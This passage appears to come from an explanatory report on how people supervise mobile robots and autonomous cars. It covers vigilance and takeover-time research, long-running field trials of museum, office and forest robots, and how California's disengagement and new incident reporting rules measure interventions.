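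Song and Wolfe (2024) partly tested this in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*. They reanalysed five online experiments in which licensed drivers watched road videos lasting a third of a second and judged whether each contained a hazard that needed an immediate response. In four of the experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the videos in one session and 4% in the other. Separate raters had scored how dangerous each video looked.

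| | Increase in misses, least dangerous quarter of hazards | Increase in misses, most dangerous quarter of hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Answers final | 32 percentage points | 12 percentage points |
| Participants could correct their answers | 37 percentage points | 6 percentage points, not statistically significant |

Hasty answers may therefore explain some of the misses when the danger is obvious, but they don't explain those when it is ambiguous. A robot driving smoothly down the wrong street seems closer to the ambiguous case.

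### Losing track of what the machine is doing

An operator may see a failure immediately and still not know what to do about it. Situation awareness is a person's understanding of what is happening around the machine and what is likely to happen next. In an experiment with a navigation task, researchers gave people an automated expert system and then made it fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept over the task strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem.

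*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* is one of several works on sharing a task between a person and a computer instead of giving it entirely to the computer.

The 1999 article presents these intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved so that she loses less awareness. Remote assistance also shares the task, but only after the robot calls for help, so the assistant has no earlier understanding of the scene to preserve.

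Over-reliance, or automation complacency, has a similar result, but in this case the operator could look at the machine and doesn't because they trust it. Bainbridge expects this whenever automation has worked acceptably for a long time. She doubts that making operators keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Someone with other work to do may be directing her attention where it seems most useful. Mitroff, one of the researchers behind the game results, thinks searchers adjust to how often each item appears and neglect the rarest. Likewise, an operator might check a robot that fails twice a day more often than one that hasn't failed all year. She would then watch the robot with the best record least closely, so its failures would be the most likely to go unrecorded.

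People can also rely on automation too little. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse. The operators made the decisions themselves anyway, so checking the computer only added to their work.

### How long a takeover takes

Most evidence on takeovers comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies in which drivers resumed control after a request or a critical event. The mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), but means under different conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

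Much of this range reflects how much time people had to respond. Drivers who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, while those with a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues discuss found mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds. People therefore partly choose how long they take, so a takeover time isn't a fixed limit on what they can do.

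Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they weren't holding a device or doing a visual task. They also responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual request alone. Age had no consistent effect.

Some drivers will need more than the ten seconds they get after a transition demand, even though these averages are shorter, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In results listed by Liang and colleagues, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If these times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for such data, about 1 in 80 of these drivers would need more than ten seconds. In a large fleet, that would happen regularly, so the car must be able to stop by itself.

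Takeover times in real cars can also differ from those in simulators. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers may have been watching the road more closely than simulator participants who were reading or using a phone.

#### Responding is not the same as regaining control

Liang and colleagues define takeover time as ending at the driver's first conscious input, typically when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10%. A driver who swerves into the next lane after one second therefore has a short takeover time, even though the response is poor. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, stress that the meta-analysis measured takeover time, not takeover quality.

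Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time to take over tend to respond quickly but control the vehicle poorly, because some overreact. More time gives steadier control up to a point, but if the request comes very early, drivers may see no reason for it and take it for a false alarm.

A remote operator starts with less information than any of these drivers. A driver is in the car, feels it move and has only one vehicle to think about, while the operator may have been helping a robot in another street a minute ago. Before she can help, she has to find out where this robot is, why it asked for help and what lies outside its camera view. Crandall's maze experiments showed a similar delay with simulated robots.

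The simulator average is therefore probably too short for remote driving. At 6 km/h, a delivery robot covers 4.5 metres in 2.72 seconds and 33 metres in 20 seconds. If the robot stops safely before calling for help, the operator has time to look around before acting.

### What request-only supervision changes

Bainbridge partly supports the view that vigilance stops mattering under request-only supervision because nobody has to watch. She says people can't watch reliably for unlikely abnormalities, so an automatic alarm with a sound signal has to do it. A loud call solves the problem of fading attention because the operator doesn't have to spot a rare event on a screen. But she also asks who notices when the alarm isn't working. If a robot doesn't detect its own mistake, it won't call, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

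Request-only supervision also makes the cold start worse, because an operator who has been waiting for a call doesn't know which street the robot is in or what the weather is like, while one who has been watching, even inattentively, may know both.

Whether an operator loses skill depends on how many robots share her, but even a large pool keeps her in practice only for common problems. In the earlier queueing example, 16 robots that each worked for 30 minutes between problems would produce about 200 calls in an eight-hour shift, which is plenty of practice with blocked paths and confusing kerbs. But if 1 call in 10,000 is an emergency that needs careful manual control, she will meet one about every 50 shifts, or every ten working weeks.

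The operator also depends on what the robot reports about the scene. Bainbridge warns that automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled. For example, if one of a robot's wheels starts to drag, the software might steer against it for an hour, until the robot can no longer hold its course and gets wedged against a wall. The robot then reports a blocked path, and the operator looks for an obstacle instead of a faulty wheel. Bainbridge advises that automatic systems should fail obviously and should also monitor unusual movements. In this case, the robot could report how hard it has been steering to one side.

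The low-prevalence effect may return when the operator answers requests. A request does not guarantee careful attention, especially when almost every answer is yes. Suppose she receives 200 requests a day and should refuse 2 of them. If she missed those as often as people missed the rarest targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, she would wrongly approve about three requests in a five-day week. This estimate is rough because the miss rate comes from baggage images.

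### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people about the low-prevalence effect doesn't seem to reduce it. In one of the five road-hazard experiments, researchers told half the participants about the effect beforehand, and it was no smaller among them.

Attempts to make people search more carefully have also worked poorly. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews several that failed. One forced people to wait before answering, and another used an eye tracker to show them which parts of the image they had missed. Recording people on video improved their detection overall but didn't reduce the disadvantage for rare targets. Having two people search the same image has produced mixed results.

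#### Inserted test events

Airport screening systems sometimes add a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. Becker and colleagues tested a similar method with students who searched for letters on a screen. In the version with eye tracking, 32 people looked for a T or an O, each of which appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials that always contained a target raised the share of targets they found in ordinary trials from 68.0% to 75.6%.

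The participants looked first at shapes that resembled the targets in the test trials, rather than inspecting more of each image. This explains the method's main weakness: in a separate experiment with 160 people, those who saw only one of the two letters in test trials got no better at finding the other.

A robot company could show its operators recordings of known failures, such as a robot turning into a cycle lane. This might help them notice the next robot that does the same, but it probably wouldn't help with a failure that nobody has seen before.

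Paavola and Moore (2025), in *The effect of prevalence in a continuous monitoring task with dynamic scenes and target events*, used a task closer to watching a robot. Participants monitored 8 to 20 pulsing discs for one that stayed faint too long. Some also had to respond to an occasional red circle. This extra task didn't help them detect the rarer events, and it made them miss more of the common ones. Test events that only check whether a robot's operator is awake could therefore make the operator miss more real problems.

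The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven remedies. 

The article reports that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and that they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no increase in false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test images did no better than having two people screen each case.

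#### Drills and rotation

More evidence supports practice. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster if they had experienced a takeover earlier in the experiment. The National Academies describe several studies in which people who trained with frequent signals later detected more signals than people who trained with rare ones, even when signals had become rare for both groups. In another experiment, several hundred practice trials made detection automatic, and performance stayed stable throughout the session.

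Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't possible. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she says training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses. In a robot fleet, every drill on a real robot is an intervention and raises the intervention rate, so a company that wants to keep the rate low has a reason to skip drills unless it counts them separately.

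Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks and feedback all improved performance. But if at least half of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes, replacing the operator every half-hour prevents only part of it. Each new operator also has to learn what the robots are doing. If that took as long as it did for Bainbridge's plant operators, a half-hour watch would need 15 to 30 minutes of preparation. Robots on a pavement are probably quicker to understand than a chemical plant, but frequent rotation still means that operators have to catch up more often.

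#### Alerts

An alert works better if people don't have to be looking at it to notice it. Besides the faster takeovers after sounds and vibrations, the National Academies report that people detect more when a signal reaches both eyes and ears. Reliability also matters. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, people responded in 0.28 seconds on average when every trial contained a hazard and the warning sounded as the hazard appeared. In a second experiment, where only half the trials contained a hazard, responses to a correct warning took 1.67 seconds. The experiments differed in other ways, so the whole gap may not come from uncertainty, but it fits the idea that people hesitate when a warning might mean nothing. Operators would have the same reason to hesitate if a robot often called them unnecessarily.

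### How far the results apply to real shifts

Even rare targets in laboratory experiments appear far more often than a good robot makes mistakes. If each image takes three seconds, a target in 1% of images appears about every five minutes. A robot that makes one undetected mistake in 160 hours of watching, roughly a month of shifts, fails about 1,900 times less often. Results measured at target rates between 50% and 1% can't safely be extrapolated that far.

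Rarer events also give researchers less data. In the road-hazard experiment that compared 10% with 1% prevalence, each participant saw about six hazards in the 1% session. The miss rate for the most dangerous hazards rose by 12 percentage points, the same as in the experiment with full feedback, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Professional training doesn't remove the effect. Expert mammographers missed 30% of cancers when they read the images in a clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when they read them in a set where cancer was common. The wartime radar observers were also trained and motivated. So it seems unlikely that robot operators would avoid the effect just because the job is real.

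Some robot failures should nevertheless be easier to spot than laboratory targets. According to the National Academies, people detect a signal better the longer it stays visible, up to about four seconds. The road videos lasted a third of a second, whereas a robot in the wrong street may stay there for ten minutes. An operator who glances at the screen every few minutes has several chances to notice that mistake, provided the picture shows which street the robot is in. She may have only one chance to notice the robot pulling out in front of a car.

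## Field trials of mobile robots outside the laboratory

A robot that works in public for months or years encounters unplanned problems at the rate they naturally occur. Supervising it constantly for that long is expensive, so some of the longest trials relied on robots that asked for help.

### Museum robots that paged for help

From 1998 to 2002, tour-guide robots drove around two museums in Pittsburgh without supervision. In *Robots in Exhibitions* (2002), Illah Nourbakhsh says the designers wanted robots that needed help only occasionally and asked for it explicitly.

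| Robot | Workplace | Started | Distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Dinosaur hall | May 1998 | Over 500 km |
| Sweetlips | Hall of North American wildlife | May 1999 | Over 185 km |
| Joe Historybot | Atrium of a history museum | July 1999 | Over 162 km |

At first, Chips sent an email to a pager as soon as it detected a failure. The developers then had the software check the result of each task, reset the device if the task had failed, and try again. For example, if the battery voltage didn't rise after a robot had plugged itself in, the robot backed out into the hallway and repeated the manoeuvre. Nourbakhsh found that this simple strategy greatly reduced the failure rate. Robots also called for help less often because they resolved some failures themselves, checking that the problem was gone before carrying on.

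The robots avoided obstacles with a very simple method based on sonar, which is inaccurate at close range, so they occasionally got stuck near a wall. This happened less than once a week, and Nourbakhsh thought it was acceptable for the sake of safe, cautious movement.

The robots averaged 72 to 216 hours between failures. If these are elapsed hours, a robot failed every three to nine days. Together the robots covered about 850 km in 2,500 days of operation, or 340 metres a day. That would mean one failure every 1 to 3 km.

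After the first two years, the robots could detect nearly every failure themselves. This is some of the best evidence for request-only supervision, although Nourbakhsh doesn't say how many failures went unreported or how the team found out about them. The task was also unusually favourable. The robots followed a fixed set of routes, some with coloured landmarks at the ends of the hallways, and visitors and museum staff could see if a robot was behaving oddly. When a delivery robot is in the wrong street, nobody nearby knows where it should be going.

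### CoBots and the people at the lift

The CoBots, four robots on wheels built at Carnegie Mellon University, escorted visitors and carried objects around office buildings. They have no arms, so they ask people nearby to press lift buttons or handle objects. Veloso, Biswas and colleagues call this "symbiotic autonomy" in *CoBots* (2015), meaning that the robot seeks outside help to make up for its limitations.

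*The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) reports that the robots drove 1,006 km in 1,280 hours between May 2011 and November 2014. They did so in 3,199 deployments on 12 floors of three buildings, mostly without anyone monitoring them. A blocked robot could first ask passers-by for help. If nobody helped, it emailed the research group its estimated position, its task and the reason it was blocked. In one case, a robot sent the email after waiting more than five minutes for help at the lifts.

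Biswas and Veloso wanted to test how well the robots tracked their position, so they counted only the times an operator had to reset a robot's position estimate. Their published intervention rate therefore excludes both kinds of request. Of the 3,199 deployments, 94% needed no reset. The rest needed 222 resets in total, an average of one every 4.5 km across all deployments.

Help at the lifts could easily outnumber these resets. If one deployment in ten included a lift ride and each ride needed two button presses, that would add about 640 interventions and reduce the mean distance between interventions from 4.5 km to 1.2 km. The 4.5 km figure is still a fair measure of position tracking, but it would be misleading as a measure of how often the robots needed people.

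More than 80% of the resets came within the first 500 metres of driving. Biswas and Veloso attribute this largely to operators entering the wrong starting position, although the average deployment was only about 310 metres long, so much of the driving fell within that distance anyway. One intervention can also cause another. When a robot needed two resets in succession, the second usually came within 500 metres of the first, probably because even the operator found it hard to enter the right position.

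The robots' surroundings also affected how far they drove between resets. With the software the team used from February 2014, the robots drove 4.4 km between resets on the fourth floor of one building and 20 km on the ninth floor. On the fourth floor, most of what the robots' sensors picked up was furniture and other things missing from their maps. About two-thirds of all deployments took place on the seventh floor, so the average mostly reflects conditions there.

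#### A separate record of position

In the CoBot trial, ceiling markers gave a partial record of the robots' positions, independent of the robots' own estimates. The team put 46 coded markers in one building, and two of the four robots carried a sensor that could read them. The average difference between a robot's estimate and its position according to the markers was 23 to 46 centimetres, depending on the floor. Some of that difference came from errors in the markers' own positions, which people had measured by hand.

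Biswas and Veloso also compared laser and camera readings with the map at 167 distinctive places, such as corridor junctions. This check is less useful than ceiling markers for finding undetected failures, because it ran only when the robot estimated that it was near one of these places, and it searched only a two-metre square for the true position. A robot whose estimated position was in the wrong corridor could therefore pass the check. A ceiling marker would expose that error because each marker has its own code.

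### Lifetime and share of time

Distance is a poor measure of how long a robot can run without specialists. According to Biswas and Veloso, the STRANDS project held a week-long marathon to show that a team of robots could keep working. Suitable measures for such a trial are system lifetime, which is how long the robots run before they need an expert, and the share of time they spend working autonomously.

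A robot can have a long lifetime but do little autonomous work if it spends most of a month on its charger and never fails. A robot that needs a push every few minutes has a very short lifetime, but it may still drive itself 90% of the time. The legged robots in a recent forest trial also needed frequent help but drove themselves most of the time.

### Legged robots in the forest

In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots*, Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues (2025) sent four-legged robots weighing about 50 kg into woods in Finland, Britain and Switzerland to map the trees and measure their trunks. They ran 16 missions between May 2023 and July 2024. For each mission, one person marked out the area on a laptop and supervised the survey. A second person, the safety operator, followed the robot with a remote control and took over to prevent collisions or get it out of dead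 ends.

The robot's software monitored progress towards each waypoint and chose another if the waypoint seemed unreachable, but it didn't call a person for help. The safety operator mostly stepped in when the robot could find no path or when choosing a new waypoint hadn't helped much. Lack of progress also prompted most of the takeovers in the robot-arm experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues.

#### What the team counted

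Although every command from the safety operator is in principle an intervention, Mattamala and colleagues counted all commands within a 10-second window as one, because the commands were scattered and operators reacted differently. Under this rule, commands at 0, 8 and 30 seconds would count as two interventions. They would count as three if every command were counted separately, and as one with a 60-second window.

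Over the 16 missions, the robots walked 4.1 km in 2.8 hours and needed 67 interventions. That is one every 62 metres, or every two and a half minutes, which is too often to meet even the lowest autonomous level on the farm-robot scale. Most interventions lasted less than 20 seconds or moved the robot less than 5 metres.

Mattamala and colleagues report shorter distances for individual missions because they define the mean distance between interventions differently. They average the lengths of the stretches the robot walked autonomously, which excludes the distance covered under manual control. A mission with two interventions has three such stretches.

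| Mission | Distance walked | Interventions | Distance divided by interventions | Average autonomous stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, first | 270 m | 2 | 135 m | 85 m |
| Forest of Dean | 665 m | 8 | 83 m | 66 m |
| Wytham Woods, June 2024, first | 82 m | 4 | 21 m | 16 m |
| Finland, second | 234 m | 0 | Undefined | 234 m |
| Switzerland, second | 149 m | 0 | Undefined | 149 m |

Averaging the stretches between interventions gives a result even for a mission without any, but that result is the length of the mission. The second Finnish mission therefore scores higher than the second Swiss one because it was longer, although the robot needed no help in either. For short missions, the measure partly reflects how far the researchers had the robot walk.

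#### High autonomy with frequent help

The robots walked autonomously for more than 80% of the distance and about 90% of the time. These figures sound much better than one intervention every two and a half minutes, but they describe the same missions. If *d* is the average distance that a person drives the robot per intervention, and *D* is the total distance travelled per intervention, then

share of distance driven autonomously = 1 − *d*/*D*

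With *d* = 5 metres and *D* = 62 metres, the share is 92%. It would be the same if the robot needed a 500-metre rescue every 6.2 km, although the robot would need people a hundred times less often. If the operator instead learned to free the robot with 2.5-metre pushes, the share would rise to 96% with the same number of interventions.

The share of time a robot works alone also doesn't indicate how far away the person can be. In the fan-out formula, a robot that works alone 90% of the time allows one person to serve at most ten robots. In the forest, however, that person would have to reach a different robot about every 15 seconds, with the robots spread out among the trees. The trial used two people for one robot.

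Averages also hide the fact that interventions cluster. Mattamala and colleagues noticed that safety operators stepped in often during some parts of a mission and hardly at all during others. This clustering could help a forester, who might avoid the difficult parts of a wood or send a person there. But it also makes leaving the robot alone for the average interval riskier, because the next problem often comes much sooner.

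### How the rule changes the result

The safety operators in the forest decided for themselves when a robot needed help. In *WildOS*, Shah, Patel and colleagues (2026) set the rule for when to help in advance, then tested the navigation system of that name on Spot, a four-legged robot. WildOS searches camera images for promising openings and records where the robot has been. They compared it with LRN, an older system that also uses images but keeps no record of places.

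In their dead-end experiment, the robot stood at a fork in front of a fence. The left-hand trail looked shorter, but the researchers had blocked it with a parked car. Each system made three runs under these rules:

- The operator intervenes if the robot gets no closer to its goal for more than 60 seconds while staying within a 10-metre radius.
- The operator then moves the robot about 5 metres along the trail that it failed to take, and hands control back.
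- A run fails if it takes more than 1,200 seconds, or if the operator has to stop the robot to prevent a collision.

WildOS turned back at the car and found the other way around every time. LRN also turned back, but it kept seeing the opening on the left and choosing it again until the operator intervened. LRN finished all three runs with one intervention in each.

Fixed rules make interventions depend less on the operator's temperament. They also help distinguish a robot going round in circles from one taking a deliberate detour, because the second robot would leave the 10-metre radius. A robot could apply the first rule itself and call for help. This rule would catch LRN's pacing back and forth, which Jiang and colleagues' stuck alert would miss because the robot kept moving. But it would miss a robot that walked quickly away from its goal, because that robot would soon leave the radius.

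LRN's result depends heavily on the first rule. Shah and colleagues say that LRN would never have finished without help. If they had told operators not to help a stalled robot, LRN would have had no interventions and three failed runs, instead of three interventions and three successes. Studies therefore need to report intervention rates together with success rates measured under the same rule.

The rule on collisions moves the most dangerous events out of the intervention count. An operator who prevents a collision has clearly intervened, and in the forest her action would have counted as an intervention. Here it makes the run a failure. This is stricter on the robot, and arguably fairer, but a reader who sees only the intervention column would miss it. (No run in the dead-end experiment failed.)

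Suppose a robot drives 4 km and stalls 40 times. In 30 of these cases, it would free itself within a minute if left alone. The operator also stops it twice to prevent a collision. Nobody needs to reset its position estimate.

| Rule | Interventions | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Every takeover, by an operator who doesn't wait (similar to the forest trial) | 42 | One every 95 m |
| Stalls of more than 60 seconds (similar to WildOS) | 10 | One every 400 m, and two failed runs |
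| Resets of the position estimate (as for the CoBots) | 0 | None in 4 km |

Researchers can't simply convert one of these results into another. If an operator frees a robot after ten seconds, the log doesn't show whether the robot would have freed itself within sixty. Disengagement reports from road tests have similar problems.

In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, the robot had to get round a circular fence. None of the three systems they compared needed an intervention in three runs, but the robot walked an average of 151 metres to the goal with LRN and 117 with WildOS. Intervention counts may therefore not reflect how much a robot wanders before reaching its goal.

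### Help that nobody records

People also help robots without touching a control. In Nourbakhsh's museum trials, most visitors treated a robot partly as a person and stepped out of its way. The CoBots depended on people doing this. When people blocked a corridor, a CoBot stopped and asked to be excused instead of looking for another route. Stepping aside changes what the robot does next, so it is an intervention under the broad definition, but none of the trials counted such acts.

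Researchers could make at least a rough count from the CoBots' logs, which recorded the people the depth cameras detected and the robots' navigation status. They could look for places where a robot stopped in front of someone and then moved on. This would not work for the kerb in Turku, where passers-by lifted two delivery robots. A robot's log might record the lift as an odd tilt, but not who helped or whether the robot would have got up the kerb alone.

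Unrecorded help makes a robot look more capable than it is, and this effect varies by location. Nourbakhsh found that museum visitors were curious about robots, while people in shopping centres and office buildings reacted much less because they had somewhere to be. A robot that relies on strangers could therefore do well in a museum and get stuck on a busy pavement. Its developers might attribute the failure to the pavement, because their museum records would omit the help the robot received there.

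Bystanders also interfere with robots. Some museum visitors pushed the robots off course to see whether they would recover, stood in their path to provoke a reaction, or pressed the red emergency button out of curiosity. One office worker blocked a corridor with cardboard boxes, and the CoBot stopped and emailed its developers, who later made the robots drive more slowly past that office to reduce the noise. A log might record this as a blocked path and a successful help request, although the underlying problem was that the worker disliked the robot.

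### Researchers who supervise their own robots

Long trials uncovered problems that build up slowly or depend on the weather. The CoBots followed such exact paths that they wore tracks into the carpets, and bright sunlight caused them to detect obstacles that weren't there. In Finland, a forest robot sank up to its body in a bog and could not continue. Mattamala and colleagues say that neither laser scanners nor cameras could have revealed such a hole in advance. The robot couldn't have asked for help beforehand, because it had no sign of danger until it was sinking.

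The researchers chose where their robots went. In the summer of 2024, the forest team avoided the part of Wytham Woods that it had used the previous October, because the undergrowth had grown to about a metre. In Switzerland, much of the forest was too dense for the robot, so the team picked a plot with less undergrowth. One robot tripped and fell there, but a person was driving it through an area where the team couldn't use autonomy, so the fall doesn't affect the autonomy figures. Mattamala and colleagues conclude that future work should concentrate on dense undergrowth.

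They also changed the robot, its sensors or its software between campaigns, which they warn makes it difficult to claim specific achievements in autonomy. In June 2024 at Wytham, the robots needed help every 33 metres on average. In Switzerland two weeks later, they needed help seven times in the first mission and once in the next three combined. The plot, the walking software and perhaps the safety operator's patience could all have contributed to these differences.

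Developers who supervise their own robot know its weaknesses, which could bias the count of interventions either way. They may step in early to protect an expensive machine, or hold back because they expect it to recover and want a good result. Like the Birmingham experiments, the forest trial provides little evidence about long, uneventful shifts, because its missions lasted only 4 to 21 minutes and problems were frequent.

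The comparison in *WildOS* has a similar limit. Shah and colleagues designed the dead end to isolate the benefit of memory, which their system has and LRN lacks. The dead end is a sound test of why one system gets stuck and the other doesn't, but it doesn't measure how often either would need help on an ordinary walk. Even on the same course, a system that completes three runs without an intervention could still need help in as many as 63% of runs, at 95% confidence.

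Rare accidents are even harder to measure. By the statistical rule used earlier for the Birmingham experiments, 2.8 hours without a serious accident would rule out only rates above about one an hour. If the CoBots had no serious accidents in their 1,280 hours, that would rule out rates above one every 430 hours. The museum robots may have run much longer. At eight hours a day, 2,500 days would make 20,000 hours. If there were no serious accidents in that time, that would rule out rates above one every 6,700 hours, but only for slow robots on marked routes inside a museum.

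## Intervention records of commercial robot fleets

Commercial fleets drive far enough to meet problems that would probably never arise in a research trial. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company's driverless taxis were covering more than four million miles a week by February 2026. That weekly distance is over 6,000 times what the CoBots drove in three and a half years. But companies decide what to publish about those miles unless a law requires more. In 2020, according to Claims Journal (2020), California's count of disengagements was the only standardised measure available to the US public.

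### What California counted

For more than a decade, California required companies that tested automated vehicles on its public roads to report their disengagements once a year. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode in any of these situations:

- The vehicle or a person detected a failure of the technology.
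- Safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control.
- In a vehicle without a driver, the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation.

Companies also had to report who started each disengagement: the vehicle's own technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger. That made the reports one of the few public records that separate operator corrections from handovers started by the machine. In Google's first report, which covered the 14 months to November 2015, test drivers took control for safety reasons 69 times, according to Automotive Fleet. The usual headline figure, miles per disengagement, counts both kinds together. A car that requests a handover 20 times gets the same score as one whose driver has to stop it 20 times over the same distance, although the second car would be much more dangerous with nobody inside.

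The definition leaves out many navigation mistakes. If a test car turns smoothly into the wrong street and the driver steers it back, the correction wasn't needed for safety, so it counts only if the company regards the wrong turn as a failure of the technology. All four corrections in the earlier delivery example might have gone unreported.

The *Final Statement of Reasons* from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says that companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones, which is broader than the text of the rule. If the DMV can read the rule that way, two companies could easily read it differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us* (2019) called disengagements a "messy statistic" because different teams reported different things.

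Help requests are mostly missing as well. The vehicle stays in autonomous mode when a remote assistant responds to its request, so there is no disengagement to report.

The reports also omit driving on private roads, in other states, in simulation and with automation below Level 3, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Above all, they omit driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for the year to November 2025, but by February 2026 its whole US fleet was driving more than that every week.

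### The figures for 2025

Permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles that year, according to the DMV. Consumer Watchdog (2026), a campaign group, tallied results for three companies from the state's data. The group used them to argue against Uber, Nuro's robotaxi partner, so its commentary is partisan, but the rates can be calculated from the counts by division. The intervals in the last column come from a standard statistical calculation.

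| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 39,000 to 99,000 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 16,600 to 22,400 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 570 to 735 |

The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about half the state total. The rest must come from other companies or from tests that the group didn't include.

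The intervals in the table account for chance variation in the number of disengagements. If disengagements occur independently at a steady rate, their number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. A fleet with a true average of 31 a year would record 20 or fewer only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true average of 12 would record 20 or more about as rarely. Zoox's 20 disengagements are therefore compatible with any true average from about 12 to 31, and dividing its mileage by those two numbers gives its interval.

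Real disengagements probably aren't independent. Interventions clustered in the forest trial, and one confusing construction site could make several cars disengage on the same day. If Zoox's 20 events were ten pairs, the interval would widen to about 33,000 to 127,000 miles.

Even so, the gaps between the companies are too large to be due to chance. Zoox's cars disengaged less often per reported mile than Waymo's, and Nuro's disengaged far more often than either.

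### Why the order is not a safety ranking

The DMV says it didn't design the reports for comparing companies. One reason is that a mile on an empty suburban road at noon counts the same as a mile through a crowded city centre.

Test drivers also differ in how readily they intervene. In the tunnel experiment, novices stepped in significantly earlier than experienced operators watching the same robot. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, but its testing may be safer.

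A company's reported disengagement rate can also get worse because its software has improved. Suppose a car disengages once per 100,000 miles on familiar streets and once per 10,000 miles in new areas. If the company tests equally in both, it reports about 18,000 miles per disengagement. Once the car drives the familiar streets well enough for commercial service, the company moves that driving to its deployment permit, which doesn't require it to report disengagements. The test record then covers only the new areas, and the reported figure falls to 10,000 even though the car drives no worse than before.

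Something like this may explain the changes in Waymo's figures. Robohub reports that the company went from 5,600 to 11,000 miles per disengagement in the reports released in early 2019. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives 29,945 for the year to November 2020. The 2025 figure, 19,234, is about a third lower, but Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week by early 2026, so the drop probably doesn't mean that its software drove better in 2020.

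Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 in 2024 to 646 in 2025, a drop too large to be chance. Consumer Watchdog takes this as a sign that the technology isn't ready, which could be right. But Nuro was also preparing a new robotaxi with Uber and the carmaker Lucid, and a change of vehicle, route or instructions to test drivers could have contributed. The three totals aren't enough to tell which of these factors did.

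Driverless tests also complicate the comparison, because nobody on board has the job of correcting the car. In the year to November 2023, 36% of California's 9.1 million test miles were driverless, based on figures in The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024). A year later the share was 12% of 4.5 million, based on figures in the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). A company that removes its test drivers removes the people most likely to start a disengagement, so its disengagement rate may improve for the same reason that the unwatched delivery robot looked better than the watched one.

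### The rules that replaced disengagement reports

California adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, as California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced. They end disengagement reporting, which the DMV now says gave no meaningful insight into safety. Besides collisions and mileage, companies report these events instead:

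| Event | Where it applies | What creates an entry |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | Tests with a driver, and Level 3 vehicles in deployment | A person takes over because of a malfunction or degradation |
| Immobilisation | Driverless tests and driverless deployment | A vehicle is stuck and needs manual intervention, such as someone driving it away |
| Hard braking | Tests with and without a driver | The vehicle brakes harder than a fixed threshold |
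| Notice of noncompliance | Tests and deployment | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation |

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) requires monthly reporting from 26 August 2026 and the first quarterly report by 30 September.

The new rules remove some noise by not counting precautionary takeovers, so a nervous test driver no longer makes the software look bad. But some precautionary takeovers correct mistakes that only a person noticed. If the car misjudges a junction while every sensor and computer is working, a company could argue that there was no malfunction and leave out the driver's correction. Whether the DMV would accept that argument will matter a good deal, because an unwatched car would not call for help when it made these mistakes.

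The other measures partly make up for this because they don't depend on the software recognising its own mistake or on a test driver's judgement. The DMV's February 2026 proposal defined hard braking as deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, with a loss of at least 3 metres per second of speed, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more. A motion sensor can record this even if the software registers no problem. Police officers also observe the car from outside, but they see only a tiny share of the driving. Neither measure would detect a car that drives smoothly and legally down the wrong street.

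Immobilisations may be the most useful addition for request-only supervision. Companies must report them in commercial service, along with miles driven, so the public should be able to calculate how often a driverless taxi gets stuck. A car that stops, asks for advice and then drives on would apparently not count, since nobody drove it manually. The new reports therefore cover only the help requests that failed to get a car moving again.

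### What companies told the Senate about remote staff

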